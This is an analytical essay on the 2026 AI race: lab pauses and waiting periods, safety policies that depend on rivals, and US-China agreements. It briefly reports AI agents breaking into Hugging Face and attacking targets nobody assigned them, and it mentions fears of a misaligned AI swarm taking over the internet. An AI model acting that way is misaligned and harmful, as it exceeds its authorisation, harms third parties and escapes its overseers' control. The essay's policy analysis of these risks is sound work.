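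A comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone. But this calculation assumes that the 60% is fixed. If rivals would go more slowly without Anthropic behind them, and that raised the chance of a good outcome to 80%, Anthropic would not have improved the odds by joining the race.

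### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is a promise to reduce enmity towards a careful rival to zero. Doing so would remove the reason to cut precautions.

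OpenAI has never publicly stopped competing to make way for another company. It came closest to joining forces with Anthropic in November 2023, when its board, having just fired Sam Altman, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger, according to Reuters. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. Three years later, both companies were talking about automating AI research within two years and were still releasing competing models.

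The wording of OpenAI's charter makes the promise easy to avoid. OpenAI judges both whether a rival is careful enough and how likely the rival is to succeed. The promise also applies only to a project that gets close before OpenAI does. OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, so it can reasonably claim to be about as close as Anthropic. The charter has no rule for a tie, although developers have the strongest reason to cut corners when a race is close.

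### Spending as if arriving late were the main danger

On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, justified his spending by how soon superintelligence might arrive. He argued that if it is possible in three years and Meta builds its data centres on the assumption that it will take five, the company will be out of position for the most important technology in history. He said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than let that happen.

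Anthropic presented the idea of a decisive lead to investors in 2023. Its pitch deck, which TechCrunch obtained, predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This hasn't happened so far. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

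Heavy spending is weak evidence of belief in a singularity, though. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much. He explained that Google could use the data centres for something else. A company could reach the same conclusion simply because it feared losing customers.

Companies that expect powerful AI soon do not always buy as much computing power as they can. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power given how much it expected so soon. Amodei answered that if Anthropic bought enough for the fastest growth he could imagine, and that growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. He was more confident about when the technology would arrive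 than about when customers would pay for it.

### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3. One o3 tester said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. In 2024, the Washington Post had reported that OpenAI completed the tests of GPT-4o in a single week to meet a launch date, and that staff were invited to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

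Ordinary competition explains most of this. A company with a fixed launch date and a rival's product about to appear will hurry its testers whether or not anyone there expects a singularity. The market was also growing so fast that even a month's delay was expensive. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled between March and July 2025, from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion.

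Companies have sometimes accepted such delays. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Amodei was closing an investment round and rivals were about to release their own models, but he delayed the release by almost a week for further tests. The tests showed the model was less capable than the staff had feared. He still called the decision "painful". In 2026 Anthropic delayed a release for longer, holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

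### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous models, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

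In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable systems unless it had adequate safety measures in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These changes fit both explanations. A company that wants to protect its market share doesn't want to be the only one following a costly rule. A company that fears superintelligence can argue that its restraint achieves little once a rival has released something just as dangerous, which is roughly what the race models predict. But every company can make this argument, and if each relaxes its rules because another might, the strictest policy in the industry offers little more protection than the weakest.

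In July 2023 OpenAI announced that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so it promised its "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, to learn how to control such a system. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. By then the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The expected date hadn't moved later in those ten months, so commercial pressure better explains the shortfall.

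### The turn of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His reason was that others would go ahead regardless, as Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September Amodei was writing that companies must slow down.

Anthropic acted first. On 4 June it called for a mechanism for the whole world to pause AI development together, and disclosed that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that automated research might push AI's abilities beyond anyone's control, and that every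 company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, which made it easier to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The request was still sensible. A company that would slow down if its rivals did is in a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma Axios used to describe the companies' position, and it most needs a way to check whether its rivals are slowing down.

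The same month, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the pause covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development. In early September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10%, but thought the company was trying its best.

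In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets nobody had assigned them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordinating among democratic countries and, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones.

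Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can see what can go wrong in current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities would be much more useful now. This is close to Bostrom's advice to go quickly until AGI and then wait, except that he wants to start slowing down a little earlier than Bostrom does.

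The belief that takeoff was near had become stronger, while the companies had become less sure that they could control what they were building. Their lead may also have mattered. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Amodei could propose a slowdown partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead of everyone else and China seemed too far behind to take advantage. A leader with time to spare can put more effort into safety, as in the race models, but neither American company was far ahead of the other.

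### A ceiling on what models may learn

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a specific limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to go beyond a common limit until they are good enough at monitoring and understanding what their models do.

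A numerical limit on a model's loss is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But loss depends on the text used to measure it, so companies would need a common test. The limit also wouldn't cover training on tasks after pretraining, which can make a model much more capable.

Limiting computing power instead would leave a different gap. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Companies can get more capability from the same chips every year, so a fixed limit on operations weakens over time.

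### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects enough acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

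This is an unusually direct case of a company acting on a forecast, and it chose caution. If AI progress does speed up further progress, a company that waits for proof may get it too late to respond. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) make the claim about current models hard to check too. Readers of both documents can't tell how close the existing models alone were to meeting the threshold.

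### How six weeks becomes two or three days

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, more than 100 other employees were following, and Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

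*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities has a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is so low because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have. When the run starts in January, it will include whatever they have learned in the meantime. If software efficiency triples every year, the same chips can do about 14% more after six weeks of progress, so the model should be somewhat better than if the run had started on schedule.

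Anthropic permanently loses only the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster than the old model does (a made-up figure). Six weeks without it would then lose Anthropic 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the same delay would lose three weeks. The estimate therefore depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which outsiders know little about.

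Amodei acknowledged in a note that the smaller research would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where competitors are months apart. Both he and Lifland could be right, because Anthropic could have a weaker product than its rivals for six weeks and lose customers while the date on which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves. The delay could be worthwhile even if it didn't move that date at all, because the next model would be better protected against theft.

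The second measure affects research more directly. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

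| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

A 14-day wait before researchers use each new model to help build the next can delay superintelligence by 37 days, because the delays add up across generations. The total delay isn't longer because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and Gould and Bostock note that it is only slightly behind.

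These figures all come from one model, which badly underestimated the speed of progress in August. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about three before a 60-day wait produced even the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, and now thinks the proposed speed is closer to 85.

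The AI Futures Project proposes alternatives that restrict the research itself. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Another option is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

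### The critics and the companies' replies

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against taking Anthropic at its word. No outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the new run start. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days, and it hasn't said that anyone will check. In support, the blog quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that no one should trust technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

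Anthropic had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it was putting off a training run by more than a month, and had listed the cost among its risks. Five weeks later, after the largest share offering on record, it presented the same delay as an act of responsibility. The earlier disclosure is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

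Shareholders didn't seem to object to the announcement, as the company's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. An index provider was also adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the share listing. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and the company has since held back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Selling a finished model can also be consistent with slowing down. The AI Futures Project wants companies to devote more of their chips to serving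 customers, because those chips then can't be used to train a successor, though the sales also help pay for the next generation of chips.

Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, but admits there is no proof that anyone timed them. In 2026 Anthropic had so many launches and financial announcements that a warning on almost any date would have been close to one.

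The charge that Anthropic is seeking a regulatory advantage is more serious. A company that has just raised $81 billion can bear government tests, resident evaluators and a 60-day wait more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. Amodei replies that the rules would apply only at or near the frontier, that states should be free to go further and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. But in October Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which would have overridden some state rules and required the government to go to court to stop a model. An Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

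OpenAI faces a similar complaint. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, without naming a limit, a date or anyone to enforce it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had already accused the company in September of publicly asking for restraint while working against mandatory outside audits in states such as Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was developing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

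Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff, which could resolve many of these doubts. An evaluator could confirm when a training run started and which model did which research. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have so far given evaluators useful access, but less than an employee would have, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

In early December Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining losses since 2023. 机器之心 reports that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly released Claude model. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post had wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on the later stages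 of training, as it might have done anyway. The charts don't prove that, but they show that Anthropic had a new and much stronger model to work on when the delay began.

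## How governments have acted on the expectation

Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first had influenced American policy for two years before Anthropic slowed down. From 2024 on, advocates of racing told officials in Washington that superintelligence was near and that China was racing to build it. AI's progress since then has made the first claim more believable. The second has much less evidence but has probably influenced policy more.

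### From an essay to the White House

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AI to automate AI research soon afterwards and the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. That September Ivanka Trump recommended the essay on social media.

Two months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) urged Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most forecasters would call superintelligence. The commission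 approved the report unanimously, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

The Trump administration preferred to let companies race to develop AI with fewer rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Scores of countries, including China, signed a pledge there to keep AI safe, open and trustworthy, but the United States did not (Fortune, 2025).

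Vice President Vance had apparently read *AI 2027* by May 2025. In an interview that month, he mentioned reading the paper by a recent guest on the podcast, almost certainly Kokotajlo (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) also names him as a reader. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't dismiss the idea, but said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario, the same fear of China keeps the Americans going until they lose control.

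In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. The plan gives no date for AGI. It argues that the country with the largest AI industry and the most users will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2080 could agree with all of that, so the plan is weak evidence that forecasts of a singularity drive policy. The government has also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under licence, which would be a strange decision if officials believed superintelligence would soon be decisive.

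The administration then moved against state AI laws. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, a December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and linked it to federal grants. The next month, the Justice Department created a task force to fight those laws in court. In 2026 the government slowly began to take dangerous models more seriously. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing one oversight order because he worried it would reduce America's advantage. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which lets federal experts examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees.

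### A lead that somebody has to spend

Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly on safety grounds. He thought that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it by pausing to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. It could then use its position of strength to get other countries to accept a safety regime.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China refrains from attacking while it falls behind, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed by the United States without intolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of one.

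Trump's remarks in September 2026 support that last objection. He said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, that is the kind of lead Aschenbrenner wanted, and it is several times longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. But Trump gave the lead as a reason not to slow down. If a government is too afraid of losing to slow down even when it is ahead, it gets no safety from its lead.

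The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticises a broader version of this policy in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. This belief rests on three promises: that extra speed will produce a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that the leader will be more secure.

Abiri disputes the promise of a lasting lead, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a fair reason to doubt that leads last, but the figure compares scores, and a small difference in scores could still represent many months of work.

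Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation, because companies invest more when they know what the law requires. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. The argument may well apply to audits and incident reports, which cost little for a company with billions in revenue, but it can't apply to a rule meant to slow AI down, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed. Anyone who wants such a rule has to argue that the added safety is worth the lost speed.

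The security argument is stronger. If models spread within months, a country that drops its safeguards also arms its enemies. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation to do the first damage, followed by biological weapons and eventually AGI that nobody controls.

### Threatening to wreck the other side's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed their alternative, mutual assured AI malfunction, in March 2025. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would notice it and would either copy it or try to stop it. (Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement in January telling Trump that America must win the "AI war".)

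"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rival powers watch each other's most advanced AI projects. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the other side can escalate from spying to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally to strikes on data centres. Under this scheme, neither side makes the bid because each knows how the other can respond. To keep the threat from causing a larger war, the paper suggests that governments agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities.

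Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres to stop what looks like ordinary software development would be hard to justify. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

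A fast takeoff makes sabotage hard to time. Early on, it would be fairly safe, but there would be little proof that it was necessary. By the time the proof was clear, there might be only weeks left to act. Even with eleven weeks and Anthropic's help, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from stolen documents.

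### A deal to slow down

The most ambitious proposal for a negotiated limit is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, each checks that the other is complying, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment.

A common objection is that no such deal will happen. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* finds the scenario's technology believable but treats the deal as absurd. The US government has given such a deal little encouragement. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

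In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. A country that believes it is a year ahead in AI would probably want similar terms, and its rival would have the same reason to refuse them.

Even a successful treaty might not last, because Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous model costs $10 billion to train today. If software efficiency triples every year and calculations per dollar double every 2.1 years, training the same model would cost about $6,000 after ten years. If a treaty also slowed research and chip development, so that the cost only halved each year, training would cost about $10 million after ten years. A government could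 easily afford that, but few private groups could pay it and hide the work. A treaty that limits only today's largest data centres would delay superintelligence for much less time than one that covers research too.

Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety research is more achievable, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety research is harder to share than information about these locks, though, because it can also make AI more useful. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became one of the methods used to build ChatGPT.

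### Does China think it is in this race?

All three strategies depend on what China's leaders believe, and the evidence is mixed. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba said his company was aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese military wants AI that helps it decide faster than its enemies, according to an expert quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

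None of this shows that the Chinese government expects superintelligence soon or thinks the first country to build it will dominate the others. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. One target is more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Douthat (2026) reports in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call the competition a race because the United States and China have such different goals. Rendall and colleagues add that China's AI programme has nothing like the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. Chinese companies have let anyone download some of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought those models would soon give one country dominance over the others.

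China's chip purchases also suggest that its government doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that expected superintelligence by 2028 would presumably buy every chip it could get. Accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on a rival makes more sense if the government expects a long competition. But Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips abroad, so the orders don't account for all the chips they use.

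The public evidence suggests that China wants to lead the AI industry but is not rushing to build superintelligence first. A secret project could exist, and the government could change its mind after seeing how American models changed mathematics this year. But American officials who say that a pause would let China build superintelligence first usually assume that China is trying to, without showing evidence.

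### How talk of a race affects the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It would make people impatient with safety work and make it harder for countries to discuss AI as a shared problem, and it could persuade other countries to join in. Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded, in work that Rendall and colleagues quote, that people and organisations linked to the United States had created almost all of the story about a Chinese race to superintelligence.

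Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare them to groups in earlier arms races that had inside information, stood to gain from competition and exaggerated the foreign threat. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say. Forecasters may also contribute to an arms race without wanting to. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* argues that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* help bring about the race they describe.

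So far, Chinese commentators have responded with more confidence than panic. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions and thought these would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Making its own chips would leave China less vulnerable to American export controls and so harder to restrain later, but it isn't a crash programme for superintelligence.

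### Two rivals who were further behind than they looked

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1942, just before the American project expanded enormously, German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept their programme small. The Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

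The work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left that winter because the original reason for the bomb had disappeared, but hardly anyone followed him. By then the project employed over 100,000 people and had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later testified that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the start. He also thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build its own bomb, but it took four, with some help from spies.

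The "missile gap" was based on an overestimate of Soviet forces. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1962 the two countries nearly went to war over missiles that Khrushchev had put in Cuba, partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind.

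In both cases, the United States kept building after it learned the truth about its rival. Proof that China isn't racing might therefore change less than advocates of restraint hope, especially now that so many companies and investors depend on fast progress.

The German atomic bomb programme is a poor comparison for Chinese AI in several ways. The German programme was small and making little progress, while Chinese companies are serious competitors, so the doubt about China mainly concerns its intentions. Americans can also download and test many Chinese models, which gives them better evidence of ability than anyone had about the German bomb. However, satellite photographs cannot show what an unreleased model can do.

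The consequences of overestimating a rival also differ. An unnecessary missile can sit in its silo for decades, but a superintelligence that the United States rushed to build and couldn't control would be dangerous even if China had never been close to building one. Underestimating a rival can also do harm, as Groves's estimate of twenty years for a Soviet bomb shows. AI companies would鈥痥eep competing for customers even if both governments lost interest in the race.

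### The agreements of autumn 2026

Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in June that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and made a much more modest agreement to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the new term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report on the agreement by China's state news agency Xinhua, called the technology "artificial intelligence"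 throughout.

Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither leader offered to limit how fast his country develops it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

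The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). It could still help, because an auditor might catch a failure like the one that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, and the text leaves open whether the measures will become law. But it sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

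On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be the most useful part of the two countries' talks, because officials who compare test results could find out whether the other side takes the danger seriously without revealing how their own models were built.

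Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Xi spoke more generally, saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

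The idea had a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is vaguer. "Major military action" could mean many things, whereas launching a nuclear weapon is a definite act. A commander who approves whatever the machine recommends is also still technically involved.

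Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition. He argued that American laboratories were the best defence against Chinese models, which he blamed for any AI-based attacks (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). OpenAI's agents, however, had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

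Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi plan to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.
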